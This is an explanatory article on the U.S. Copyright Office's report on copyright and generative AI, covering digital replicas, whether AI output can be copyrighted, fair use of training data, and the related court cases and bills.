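# The U.S. Copyright Office and its report on generative AI

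## What is the Copyright Office, and why did it write a report on AI?

The U.S. Copyright Office is the federal agency that administers American copyright law. It is part of the Library of Congress, and its head is called the Register of Copyrights. Between July 2024 and May 2025 the office published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, a three-part report on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to a user's instructions. The parts cover cloned voices and faces, copyright in AI output, and the use of copyrighted works to train AI models. Shira Perlmutter was Register throughout. The White House moved to dismiss her a day after the third part appeared, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court let her stay for now, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now* (2026).

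### What the office does

The office registers claims to copyright. An applicant files a form, pays a fee and deposits a copy of the work, and the office decides whether the claim qualifies. It keeps its records open to the public, and the Library of Congress may take deposited copies of published works for its collections.

Section 701(b) of the Copyright Act, reprinted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 7*, lists the Register's wider duties. The Register advises Congress on copyright issues at home and abroad, gives information and assistance to federal agencies and the courts, takes part in international meetings, and conducts studies. The duties to advise Congress and conduct studies are the basis for the AI report.

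Judges must sometimes ask for the office's help. *What Chevron's Reversal May Mean for AI & Copyright* (Chauvet and Mello, 2024) gives two examples. If one side in a lawsuit alleges that the copyright owner knowingly put false information in a registration application, the judge must ask the Register whether the office would have refused the registration had it known the truth. The three judges who set royalty rates for certain compulsory licences must also send the office any novel question about the meaning of the Copyright Act.

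The office had also dealt with fair use, the central defence in the lawsuits over AI training, before it wrote about generative AI. Federal law forbids people to break the digital locks on copyrighted works, and every three years the Register recommends exceptions. In the 2021 round she considered text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of works. She concluded that existing case law did not make all such mining fair use, but she recommended a narrow exception for researchers who would not use the works for their expressive content. The office also contributed to the government's positions in two recent Supreme Court cases on fair use, *Google v. Oracle* and *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, as it noted in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025).

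### Who appoints the Register

The President appoints the Librarian of Congress to a ten-year term, with the advice and consent of the Senate, under the U.S. Code's *Appointment and term of service of Librarian of Congress*. The Librarian appoints the Register, who works under the Librarian's "general direction and supervision" and needs the Librarian's approval for any regulation. Section 701 gives the President no part in choosing the Register.

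The Copyright Office advises Congress and is part of the Library of Congress, but it also administers a federal statute, a job normally done by the executive branch. Some lawmakers have wanted to move the office for years. In 2017 the House passed a bill by Representative Bob Goodlatte to let the President appoint the Register of Copyrights, but the bill stalled in the Senate.

The House tried again on June 8, 2026, when it passed the *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act* by voice vote. The bill would end the Library's supervision of the office. The President would appoint the Register with the Senate's consent, after senior members of four congressional committees jointly recommended three people whom the President "may consider". Congressional leaders would take over choosing the Librarian.

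Supporters argue that much of the office's work is executive, according to Roll Call's *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power* (2026). Opponents fear that the change would politicise copyright and AI policy. One opponent is the Re:Create Coalition, whose members include the American Library Association and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The attempt to dismiss Perlmutter, which closely followed a report on AI training, lends some support to the opponents' fear. Goodlatte, now out of Congress, has lobbied on the bill for the Walt Disney Company, a large copyright owner. The Senate received the bill on June 9, and LegiScan's *US HB6028* still listed no later action in September 2026, so the older arrangement remains the law.

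### Copyright, registration, infringement and fair use

The Constitution allows Congress to give authors exclusive rights in their writings for a limited time. The Copyright Act grants these rights in "original works of authorship", including the rights to copy a work and to make new works derived from it. U.S. courts have not recognised copyright in anything without a human author.

An author does not have to register a work to own the copyright in it. But registration brings certain benefits, and an owner generally needs it before suing for infringement, so the office's decisions matter to anyone who wants to enforce a copyright.

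Infringement means using one of the owner's exclusive rights without permission or a legal excuse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, an owner who claims that a new work infringes must prove that the defendant actually copied the earlier work and that the new one is "substantially similar" to it. Owners often prove copying indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the original. With an AI system, access might mean that the work was in the training data. Training raises a separate claim, whatever the system later produces, because developers usually make digital copies of the works they train on. By one survey's count, copyright owners have filed more than 150 lawsuits against AI companies in the United States.

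The usual answer to the claim about training is fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts decide it case by case, on four factors that Congress wrote into the Copyright Act:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. the amount taken, and how substantial a part of the whole work it is;
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value.

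Courts can also consider factors that are not on the list, and no formula combines them. For the first factor, courts ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character, as a parody does. A use can be more or less transformative, as the Supreme Court stressed in 2023. The Court has called the effect on the market the most important of the four factors.

### What legal weight the report carries

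The report is advice, and no court has to follow it. A refusal to register a work, by contrast, directly affects the applicant, who can challenge it in federal court.

Judges may still find the report persuasive. In *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), the Supreme Court treated an agency's opinions as a body of experience that judges may consult, and which may have "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". How much an opinion counts depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the matter, how sound its reasoning is, and how well the opinion fits with what the agency said before and afterwards.

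Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, agencies could get stronger deference than under *Skidmore*. A court that found a statute unclear had to accept the responsible agency's reading if that reading was reasonable. The Court ended this rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on June 28, 2024, about a month before Part 1 of the AI report came out. It held that judges must use their own judgment to decide legal questions, even technical ones within an agency's expertise, but it cited *Skidmore* with approval.

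Lawyers disagree about how much this changed for copyright. Chauvet and Mello expected more challenges to the office's positions and thought courts might issue conflicting rulings. Liu and Van Voorhis (2025), in *Copyright after Loper Bright*, expected little change, because courts had already mostly applied *Skidmore* to the office's views. Even when judges cited *Chevron*, they often also did their own analysis, as in a 2012 ruling that upheld the office's view that internet retransmission of television does not qualify for the cable licence.

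Liu and Van Voorhis seem right about the AI report. In 2014, a federal appeals court refused *Chevron* deference to the office's own manual on registration, and there is no better reason to give it to a policy study. The lower *Skidmore* standard has not hurt the office much. The same court said in 2017 that judges who applied it had no trouble accepting the office's positions.

The *Skidmore* test favours the report's position on human authorship more than its position on generative AI training. The office has required a human author for decades, and the federal appeals court in Washington gave weight to that history in March 2025 when it ruled that a work needs one. The court observed that the office had adopted the requirement before Congress passed the current Copyright Act, and inferred that Congress had meant to keep it. The office has no comparable history on generative AI training.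 It also limited Part 3 to current circumstances and public information, and declined to give an opinion on specific cases. Part 3 is still only a pre-publication version. Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* notes that even a final version would not be binding law, though it could carry persuasive weight with courts.

### How the report came about

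As early as 1965, the office asked in its annual report whether a work was basically human, with the computer as an assisting instrument, or whether a machine had conceived and executed the expression itself. That question still applies. Barbara Ringer, who then ran the office's Examining Division and later became Register, would not reject works merely because their makers had used a computer, and pointed out that a typewriter is also a machine. In 1978 a national commission on new technology and copyright agreed with the office's approach but thought authorship by artificial intelligence too speculative to discuss in depth.

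By 2022 applicants were naming AI systems as authors on registration forms. That February the office's appeals board refused to register an image that the applicant said a computer algorithm had made autonomously. In October Senators Chris Coons and Thom Tillis, the leaders of the Senate's subcommittee on intellectual property, wrote to Perlmutter and the head of the patent office to ask for guidance on what the law on generative AI should be. The two officials replied in December that the Copyright Office intended, among other steps, to open a formal inquiry.

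On March 16, 2023, the office announced its AI initiative and issued guidance on registering works containing AI-generated material. Applicants had to disclose any such material beyond a trivial amount and explain what the human author had contributed. Nearly 90 people spoke at the office's four public listening sessions in April and May, which covered literary works and software, visual art, audiovisual works, and music. Almost 2,000 people attended each of two webinars that summer.

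The formal inquiry followed on August 30, 2023, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), a Notice of Inquiry with 34 numbered questions, many of them in several parts. They covered the training of AI models, copyright in AI output, liability when an output infringes, and the imitation of an artist's identity or style. Three of them lead fairly directly to the three parts of the report:

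- Should Congress create a new federal right, similar to the state laws that protect a person's name and likeness, to cover AI-generated material?
- Can a person who uses a generative AI system ever be the "author" of what it produces, for instance by choosing the training material or by giving it a series of prompts?
- How should a court measure the effect of training on the market for a work? Should it ask whether AI output competes with that one work, with everything by the same author, or with the general class of works?

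Other questions were technical. The office asked, for example, whether a model can "unlearn" what it learned from a particular work, and whether anyone without access to the dataset can tell that a developer used that work.

The notice treated some questions as more open than others. The office acknowledged disagreement about whether and when copying for AI training infringes, and asked for views. But it wrote that it believed the law was already clear that only human works qualify for copyright, and asked where to draw the line.

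The office had received more than 10,000 comments by December 2023. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) reports that they came from all 50 states and 67 countries. The commenters included authors, performers, publishers, technology companies, libraries, sports leagues and a class of middle school students. About half of the comments discussed copyright in AI output, and the overwhelming majority addressed at least one of the questions about training. Because people chose whether to answer the notice, the comments are better evidence of the arguments on each side than of how many Americans hold them.

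The office published its conclusions in stages, on dates listed on its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* page. Part 1, on digital replicas, came out on July 31, 2024. Part 2, on whether AI output can be copyrighted, followed on January 29, 2025, and in it the office promised that its work on training would also cover licensing and the allocation of any liability. The office released a pre-publication version of Part 3, on generative AI training, on May 9, 2025, citing inquiries from Congress and interest from stakeholders. That version has long sections on fair use and licensing, but no separate section on how to divide liability between an AI system's developer and its user.

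## What does the report say about cloned voices and about owning AI output?

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) concerns digital replicas, the office's term for videos, images and audio recordings that have been digitally made or altered to depict a real person realistically but falsely. Its opening example is a song from April 2023 with AI imitations of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. The song drew more than fifteen million views on social media, and neither singer knew about it before it came out. The office concluded that existing laws left too many gaps and that Congress should pass a new one.

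### Why existing law fell short

Copyright does little for a person whose voice someone has cloned, because it protects works, such as a song or a recording, and a voice is not a work. People who appear in a photograph or film often do not own its copyright.

Most of the protection comes from state law. Many states recognise a "right of publicity", which lets people control the commercial use of their name, image or voice. But some states have no such right, some protect only people whose identity has commercial value, and some leave out voices. These laws also typically apply only to commercial uses such as advertising and merchandise, so they do not cover a pornographic deepfake that somebody posts for free.

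Federal law has similar gaps. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. Trademark law forbids false endorsements, but most federal courts require proof that consumers know the supposed endorser. The Federal Communications Commission can pursue robocalls with cloned voices but not websites where users post deepfakes. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and payment for replicas after its 2023 strike, but the office thought similar agreements unrealistic in many other industries.

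### The law that the office proposed

The new right would belong to everyone, famous or not. It would cover only replicas that are hard to tell from the real person, so it would exclude caricatures and borrowed catchphrases.

A person would be liable for distributing a replica or making it available, whether or not the use was commercial, but not simply for creating one. The office reasoned that private experiments are usually harmless. The distributor would have to know that the material was a replica of a real person and that the person had not authorised it. The office rejected a "should have known" standard because it might make people liable for innocently sharing a convincing fake. It also rejected National Public Radio's proposal to require an intent to deceive, because a replica that deceives no one can still be used to harass a person or profit from a singer's voice.

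The office saw no need for the right to continue after death. The talent agency WME wanted estates to have protection, while the law professor Jennifer Rothman warned that this could help long-dead celebrities replace new performers. If Congress did protect heirs, the office recommended an initial term of less than twenty years, perhaps extended while the persona remained in commercial use.

People could license their replicas but could not sell the rights to them. The office suggested limiting most licences to five or ten years, so that a singer who signed a bad contract early in their career could renegotiate. When a licence ended, a record label could keep selling recordings it had already made with the cloned voice but could not make new ones. Licences involving minors would need extra safeguards, such as court review.

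The office's proposal would give online platforms a strong reason to remove replicas. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post, and the office wanted to exclude replica claims from that protection. A platform could still avoid liability by promptly removing a replica after learning it was unauthorised or receiving a reliable notice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that platforms facing expensive lawsuits would give in to demands for censorship. The office answered that the people who post replicas are often anonymous and the platform is often best placed to stop the harm.

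The hardest question was how to protect free speech. Film studios wanted a list of exempt uses, such as documentaries and satire, so that producers would know what was allowed before they spent money. The office preferred to let courts weigh factors including the purpose of the use, whether it was deceptive, whether the replica was labeled and how much harm it did. It worried that a general exemption for expressive works would protect the fake Drake song. That concern is fair, but the office also acknowledged that courts already use at least five balancing tests for state publicity rights, with conflicting results. It quoted a scholar who called the case law a "dumpster fire". A federal balancing test could have the same problem unless Congress defined the factors more clearly than the states have.

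Victims could obtain court orders and damages, even if they could not prove a financial loss. States could give more protection than the federal law. The office did not want to replace state laws entirely, because people in some states would then lose rights they already have.

### The NO FAKES Act

Senators had published a discussion draft of a similar law, the NO FAKES Act, in 2023. Unlike the office's proposal, the draft protected people for 70 years after death, listed exempt categories such as news, documentaries and parody, and offered platforms no safe harbour. It also made people liable for producing a replica, not just for spreading one.

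The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act on June 18 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) adds that platforms would have to monitor for replicas and could owe up to $750,000 per work. A monitoring duty would go further than the office's proposal, which would require a platform to act once it has knowledge or reliable notice of a replica.

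The free-speech dispute has continued. In *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) argued that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real harms to privacy. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reported that a few senators also raised First Amendment concerns but thought they could resolve them before a full Senate vote.

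The bill was awaiting consideration by the full Senate in mid-July, according to *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* (Siler, 2026). On November 17, 2026, the Congressional Research Service still named only state publicity laws and federal trademark law as possible remedies for a simulated voice, so the bill had probably not become law by then.

### Why the office left out artistic style

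Many commenters wanted protection for artistic style as well. One complained in late 2023 that the top Google result for the artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation of McKernan's work. The office took these concerns seriously but did not recommend that the new law cover style.

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself. A style is hard to define apart from particular works, and the office saw policy reasons against giving anyone property-like rights in it. Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had argued that later artists need to be free to build on existing styles. Artists already have some remedies. An imitation may infringe copyright if it reproduces protected parts of a specific work, and a seller who passes it off as the artist's own may violate unfair competition law. The office was willing to reconsider if these remedies proved inadequate.

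### Why prompts alone do not make someone an author

Part 2, on copyright in AI output, also relies on the distinction between ideas and expression. The office argued that prompts are essentially instructions that convey ideas, which copyright does not protect. The AI system then determines how to express those ideas, so a person who supplies only prompts has too little control over the result to be its author.

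The office illustrated this by asking an AI system for a picture of a cat with glasses and a pipe, dressed in a robe and reading the Sunday paper. The prompt also gave instructions about lighting and style. The system produced the glasses and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood environment" the office had also requested, according to IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025). It also filled in details the prompt had left open. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose and expression, the clothes under the robe, and an incongruous human hand. George and Bjorklund (2025) point out in *Generative AI and the Copyright Office* that identical prompts can also produce different outputs.

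Users often revise a prompt many times, which the office compared to "re-rolling" dice in a passage that the National Law Review quotes. Each attempt gives the user another picture to choose from, but no more control over how the system makes it. By choosing one, the user accepts the system's interpretation. *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, on the copyright blog The Illusion of More, likens this "authorship by adoption" to claiming copyright in a work one has found.

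The office limited its conclusion to "current generally available technology", and better technology could weaken part of the argument. A system that followed instructions more closely would have included the wood. But even a system that followed every instruction would have to fill gaps, because a prompt of ordinary length cannot specify everything in a picture, so the gaps support the office's conclusion better than the missed instructions do.

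### How a person can own part of the result

Someone who uses AI as an aid but still creates the expression keeps the copyright. By January 2025 the office had registered hundreds of works that contained AI-generated material, and each registration covered only the human contribution.

Authors can obtain protection by giving the system their own work, if that work remains perceptible in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova produced the image "Rose Enigma" by feeding a hand-made drawing and text prompts into an AI system. The office registered the human drawing still visible in the image, but not what the system added. In the office's view, an author who starts from a drawing can foresee the output better than someone who applies prompts to an unknown starting point.

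In December 2023, by contrast, the office had refused to register "SURYAST", an image that an AI system made from the applicant's own photograph and Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, because the system had determined how to combine the two pictures. The decisions are compatible if one separates the original human work from the machine's treatment of it, since Kashtanova's registration gives no rights in the treatment.

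The other way is to arrange or modify AI-generated material creatively. Kashtanova had earlier written a graphic novel, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and illustrated it with images from the AI system Midjourney. In February 2023 the office decided that copyright covered the text, and the selection and arrangement of the text and images, but not the individual images. Copying a single picture from the book would therefore not infringe Kashtanova's copyright, though copying several pages might.

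The office applied similar reasoning to a single picture in early 2025, soon after Part 2 came out. Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI company Invoke, made "A Single Piece of American Cheese" by generating an image and then repeatedly selecting areas for the software to fill with new material. The office registered his selection and arrangement of the AI-generated pieces. The law firm McKool Smith sees the decision as reinforcing the office's position. The decision also shows how much the method can matter, because Keirsey chose what went where, while the office's cat prompt left most of the composition to the system.

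### Why the office wanted no new legislation on AI output

The office did not ask Congress for a new law in Part 2, as it had in Part 1. It thought existing principles were flexible enough and expected courts to give more guidance on human authorship. It doubted that a statute would make the law much clearer, since someone would still have to examine the human contribution to each work.

Some commenters argued that protecting AI output would benefit the public by encouraging people to produce more works. Others feared that a flood of such output would give people less reason to create. The office concluded that nobody had made the case for extra protection, either through copyright or through a separate right for AI-generated content. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website on AI and copyright, reproduces the list that includes this conclusion.

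### The camera and the commissioned artist

Critics of the office's view compare AI systems to cameras. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a photograph could have an author, after a printing company copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde. The Court held that copyright can protect a photograph if the photographer makes creative decisions, for instance about composition, arrangement and lighting. The critics argue that a person who uses AI also has a picture in mind and uses a machine to produce it.

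The office instead compares the user to "a client who hires an artist" and gives only "general directions". The client may have the idea for a portrait, but the artist decides how to paint it.

The comparison with Sarony does not help someone who types one short prompt, because Sarony arranged the scene that his camera recorded. But many photographers control much less than he did. A tourist's snapshot can have copyright, although it takes a second and contains details the tourist never noticed. One can reasonably ask why a person who spends days refining a picture with prompts should get no copyright. The office's comparison with commissioning an artist is also imperfect, since the artist would normally own the copyright in a commissioned portrait, while nobody owns it in a picture that the law treats as the machine's work.

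The office still has the better argument about ordinary prompts. American copyright law does not protect effort alone, and even the tourist decides where to point the camera and can see roughly what it will record. The user's case is stronger when the prompts are detailed enough to determine much of what appears in the picture.

### What the courts have decided

The leading case on human authorship, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, did not involve that problem. In 2022, the office's appeals board refused to register an image that Stephen Thaler credited entirely to his AI system. He sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in March 2025. The court relied on the office's long history of requiring a human author and on how the Copyright Act uses the word "author". The Act refers to authors' lifespans, family members, nationalities and signatures, which a machine does not have.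 The Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 2026.

The court did not decide how much a human has to do to count as the author, or whether the Constitution requires a human author. If the Constitution does, Congress could not give copyright to purely machine-made works. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had made and used the system, but the court held that he had raised this too late.

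*Allen v. Perlmutter*, a case in the federal court in Colorado, directly tests the office's view of prompts. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won an art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He said he entered at least 624 prompts and then edited the image. The office refused registration in September 2023 because he would not exclude the AI-generated parts from his claim.

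Allen asked the court in August 2025 to rule in his favour without a trial. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, he compared using Midjourney to using a camera and argued that his prompts were deliberate steps towards an image he had in mind, rather than left to chance. Professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting him, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. The U.S. Copyright Office responded in January 2026 with its own request for judgment, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), arguing that Allen was trying to claim expression that Midjourney had created.

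On November 17, 2026, the Congressional Research Service described the question as unsettled. It reported no decision, though both requests had been filed. Allen's hundreds of prompts make his case a harder test of the office's argument than the cat picture. If he wins, the office may have to reconsider its view that revising a prompt is like rolling the dice again. But a trial judge's ruling would not bind courts elsewhere, and the losing side could appeal.

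## When does the report say AI training is fair use?

Part 3 of the report concludes that some training is fair use and some is not. The U.S. Copyright Office found that building a generative AI system usually involves copying that would infringe without a licence or a defence. Whether fair use excuses that copying depends on which works the developer copied, where it got them, what the system is for and how well the developer controls its output.

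### Where the copying happens

Developers copy works before training begins, when they download them, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and make filtered versions. The office thought this clearly involved the owner's exclusive right to copy, and most commenters agreed or did not dispute it. The right is involved even if developers delete the files afterwards.

Training creates more copies, because the developer loads the dataset onto faster storage and feeds it to the model in batches. Some of the batch copies may be too brief to count. A federal appeals court held that streamed television data that stayed in a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds was not a copy in the legal sense. Whether the batch copies count probably matters little, since the developer has already made longer-lasting ones.

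It is harder to say whether the finished model is a copy. A model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights. The advocacy group Public Knowledge pointed out that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes, while its training images take up about 80,000, so the weights cannot contain all the images. But models memorise some works. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that one language model had memorised at least 1 percent of a dataset of more than 200 million documents. In another experiment, an image model given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produced a near-duplicate of a portrait from its training data.

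The office reasoned that the portrait must have been in the weights in some form, much as a JPEG file stores a photograph as numbers. It concluded that copying a model's weights can infringe copyright if the model retains substantial protected expression from a work. This could affect companies that download a model they had no part in training.

Many AI systems also look up documents when a user asks a question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This involves copying the documents, whether the developer puts them in a database beforehand or the system fetches them from the web after the user asks.

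The office thought that outputs likely infringe if they closely resemble a film still, a cartoon character or a news story, but it left the question of who should be liable to a later part of the report.

### Why the purpose of the model matters

The office relied heavily on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Warhol had made a portrait of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed the portrait to a magazine. Warhol had changed how the picture looked, but the Supreme Court found that the licence served substantially the same purpose as the photograph. The office concluded that courts should judge each use of a work separately and consider the ultimate purpose of the copying.

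By this test, training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset "will often be transformative". The office gave the example of Raymond Chandler's novel *The Big Sleep*, which people read for pleasure. A language model trained on it might instead be used to translate emails or correct grammar.

But the office thought some training much more transformative than other training:

- A model that helps a website moderate its content has a very different purpose from the books and articles in its training data.
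- A music model that generates new recordings is "at best, modestly transformative", because it competes for the same listeners as the recordings it learned from. Using the same model to remove distortion from recordings would be more transformative.
- Training an image model on a popular animated series so that it can generate the show's characters is hard to see as transformative at all.

Retrieval is less likely to be transformative when the system summarises a news article than when it links to it. A developer can strengthen its fair use case by making the model refuse requests to reproduce copyrighted works or write fiction.

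This approach is sensible but hard to apply to a chatbot, which may correct one user's grammar and write a detective story for another. The office acknowledged that a model can serve transformative and non-transformative purposes at once, but did not say how a court should weigh them.

### Two arguments that the office rejected

AI companies argued that training is always transformative because it is "non-expressive". Anthropic said it used works to analyse statistical relationships between words and concepts, not for their expressive purpose. The office disagreed because language models learn how authors select and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which is "the essence of linguistic expression". Developers of image models could train them on footage from street-view cars and security cameras, but often choose attractive stock photographs because they want attractive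 output.

The stock photographs are good evidence that developers value expression. But Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, three law professors who commented together, had made the narrower argument that training does not communicate the author's expression to a new audience. The office's evidence does not fully rebut their argument, because a model can learn from an author's expression without ever showing it to anyone.

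The other argument was that AI learns from books as people do. The office replied that people have no general right to copy books in order to learn, so a student who copied every book in a library could not call it fair use. AI training also makes perfect copies, and the resulting model can create works at superhuman speed and scale. The office quoted law professor Robert Brauneis, who argued that training "transcends the human limitations" on which copyright's rules depend.

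The student example is convincing as an argument about how developers obtain books. It is less useful when a developer has bought the books, because a student who buys a novel may also learn from it and write a competing one. In that case, the office has to rely on its point about speed and scale.

### Profit, piracy and safeguards

Commercial use counts against fair use to some degree. The office wanted courts to look at the actual use instead of whether an organisation is a charity or a company. Some commenters complained of "data laundering", in which a company funds a nonprofit to build a dataset for research and then uses that dataset in a commercial product. The office considered financial relationships between the parties relevant. It also thought that a company's use might not be commercial if it trained a model for a research paper or gave away the weights.

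The office thought that knowingly training on pirated works should count against the developer but not decide the case. The Supreme Court has doubted whether bad faith matters to fair use. The office replied that those doubts arose in cases where the defendant had used a work despite the owner's refusal of permission. It considered piracy more serious because owners have a right to control access to their works, even when someone wants to make fair use of them.

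The second factor, the nature of the work, favours the owner of a novel more than the owner of computer code. Several commenters said this factor rarely matters much.

Developers generally copy whole works, which normally weighs against them under the third factor. Courts had allowed Google to scan millions of whole books because its search engine needed the full text to search them. The office found the need less clear for AI, since a large model does not depend on any particular book. But it accepted that developers may need huge numbers of complete works to match the performance of current models.

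Copying whole books also counts less heavily against an AI developer if safeguards effectively keep users from getting the text. Google Books showed at most three snippets per search, each about an eighth of a page, and permanently blocked parts of every book. AI developers can block prompts that ask for copyrighted text, train the model not to reproduce it and filter the output. Parties often dispute whether these measures work. Music publishers told a court that Anthropic's safeguards were easy to evade, while Meta argued that users could not get more than 1 percent of any book out of its Llama model.

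### Three kinds of market harm

The simplest harm is lost sales. If a model gives users a near-copy of a book, some will not buy the book. A detailed summary of a news article can have the same effect. The office thought the harm especially clear for datasets made for AI training, because the main customers for those datasets are AI developers, who don't buy them if they train on them without a license.

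Market dilution can occur even if no output copies anything. If thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, the office argued, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written novels the AI was trained on, and may have more trouble finding them. The office called this "uncharted territory", but noted that the Copyright Act refers to the "effect" of a use on the potential market without limiting the kind of effect.

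The office had less evidence for dilution than for lost sales. One of its few concrete examples was the case of a man whom prosecutors accused of collecting more than $10 million in royalties by fraudulently streaming AI-generated songs. The scheme took money from other musicians, but because the streams were fraudulent, the case is little evidence of whether real listeners would switch to AI music.

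The office also counted competition from works in an author's style as market harm, although it had declined in Part 1 to recommend protecting style. If courts accept this theory, a developer could lose a fair use case partly because of outputs that would be lawful on their own.

The last harm is lost licensing fees. This argument can become circular, since an owner can always say that the defendant should have paid. Courts therefore count only markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The office thought some training markets qualified. Shutterstock, which licenses stock images, reportedly earned $104 million from AI licensing in one year, and the academic publisher Wiley expected $44 million from its deals. But nobody has an easy way to license millions of online reviews and personal blogs. The office said that where licensing is impracticable, there is no market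 to harm and the fourth factor may favour the developer.

Courts sometimes also consider how a use benefits the public. The office saw strong claims on both sides and did not think they changed the balance.

### A use likely to be fair, and one unlikely to be

At one end of the range of uses, the office considered noncommercial research likely to be fair if it does not allow the system to reproduce parts of the works. A university might, for example, train a model on novels to study how English has changed. The office considered uses at the other end unlikely to be fair. A company might, for example, take the same novels from a pirate site, even though the publishers were willing to license them, and sell a system that writes fiction without restrictions.

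Both developers copy whole novels, so the nature of the works and the amount copied are the same. But the university has a different purpose from the novelists, earns nothing from the model and does not offer readers a substitute. The company sells to the novelists' customers, uses pirated copies and trains without a licence it could have bought.

The office said that many uses would fall somewhere in between. For example, a company might buy its books and block infringing output, but still sell a system that writes competing novels. The office concluded that using vast numbers of works commercially to produce competing expressive content "goes beyond established fair use boundaries", especially if the developer obtained the works illegally. The word "especially" implies that this company's fair use defense could fail even though it bought the books.

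### Why the office would leave licensing to the market

The office recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now. Companies were already signing deals, and some had trained image and music models entirely on licensed or public-domain works. The office did not think this proved that licensing could work for every model. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that meaningful payments to individual copyright owners could cost developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

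Congress could instead create a compulsory licence, which would let developers use works without permission if they paid a set royalty. Copyright owners generally disliked this idea because they would lose control over their works and prices, as did technology companies, which thought they owed nothing. The office worried that a compulsory licence would take years to design, discourage more flexible deals and be hard to remove. Congress created one for music in 1909 because it feared a monopoly in player piano rolls, and by the 1960s record companies considered it too important to give up.

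The office also disliked opt-out systems, under which developers could use any work unless its owner objected. The European Union has such a rule for text and data mining. In the office's view, opt-outs conflict with the basic principle that a user needs the owner's consent. They can also be impractical. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs to stay away, but an illustrator whose pictures appear on someone else's site does not control that file. Opting out also does little about models already trained on the work.

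If licensing failed for a particular type of work, the office preferred extended collective licensing. An organisation representing many copyright owners would negotiate with developers for every owner in the field who had not opted out. Owners would keep more control than under a compulsory licence, because the government would supervise the system but not set the price. The office also asked the Justice Department for guidance on whether collective licensing for AI needs an exemption from antitrust law.

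The advice to wait depends partly on how courts rule. The office noted that some companies may be reluctant to buy licences while they think fair use will protect them.

### What the courts have decided since

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025, within weeks of Part 3's release. Both found that training a language model on books was highly transformative and was fair use in the cases before them.

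In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup treated the company's training separately from its library. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books, which he considered fair use. He ruled that it was not fair use to download more than seven million pirated copies and keep them in a permanent central library, even though the company used some of them for training. Anthropic later settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

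In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria considered Meta's downloads from pirate libraries together with the training they were used for. He thought the piracy was relevant, but Meta still won. His approach is closer than Alsup's to the office's view that piracy should count without being decisive. Alsup's approach gives copyright owners a stronger claim over pirated copies, but little claim against a developer that buys its books.

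The judges also disagreed about market dilution. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. He reasoned that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria found the comparison unconvincing, because one person with an AI system can produce countless works with very little effort. He thought dilution would often defeat a fair use defence, but the authors suing Meta had offered no meaningful evidence of it.

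Neither judge accepted lost fees for training licences as a market harm. That is a setback for the office's analysis, which treated the availability of licences as a reason to rule against the developer.

The third ruling went against the developer. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write short summaries of legal points, called headnotes. A contractor for ROSS used thousands of them to write about 25,000 memos, and ROSS trained its software on the memos to pick the passages from court opinions that best answered a question. The software showed users only passages from existing opinions, which are free of copyright, and did not generate text.

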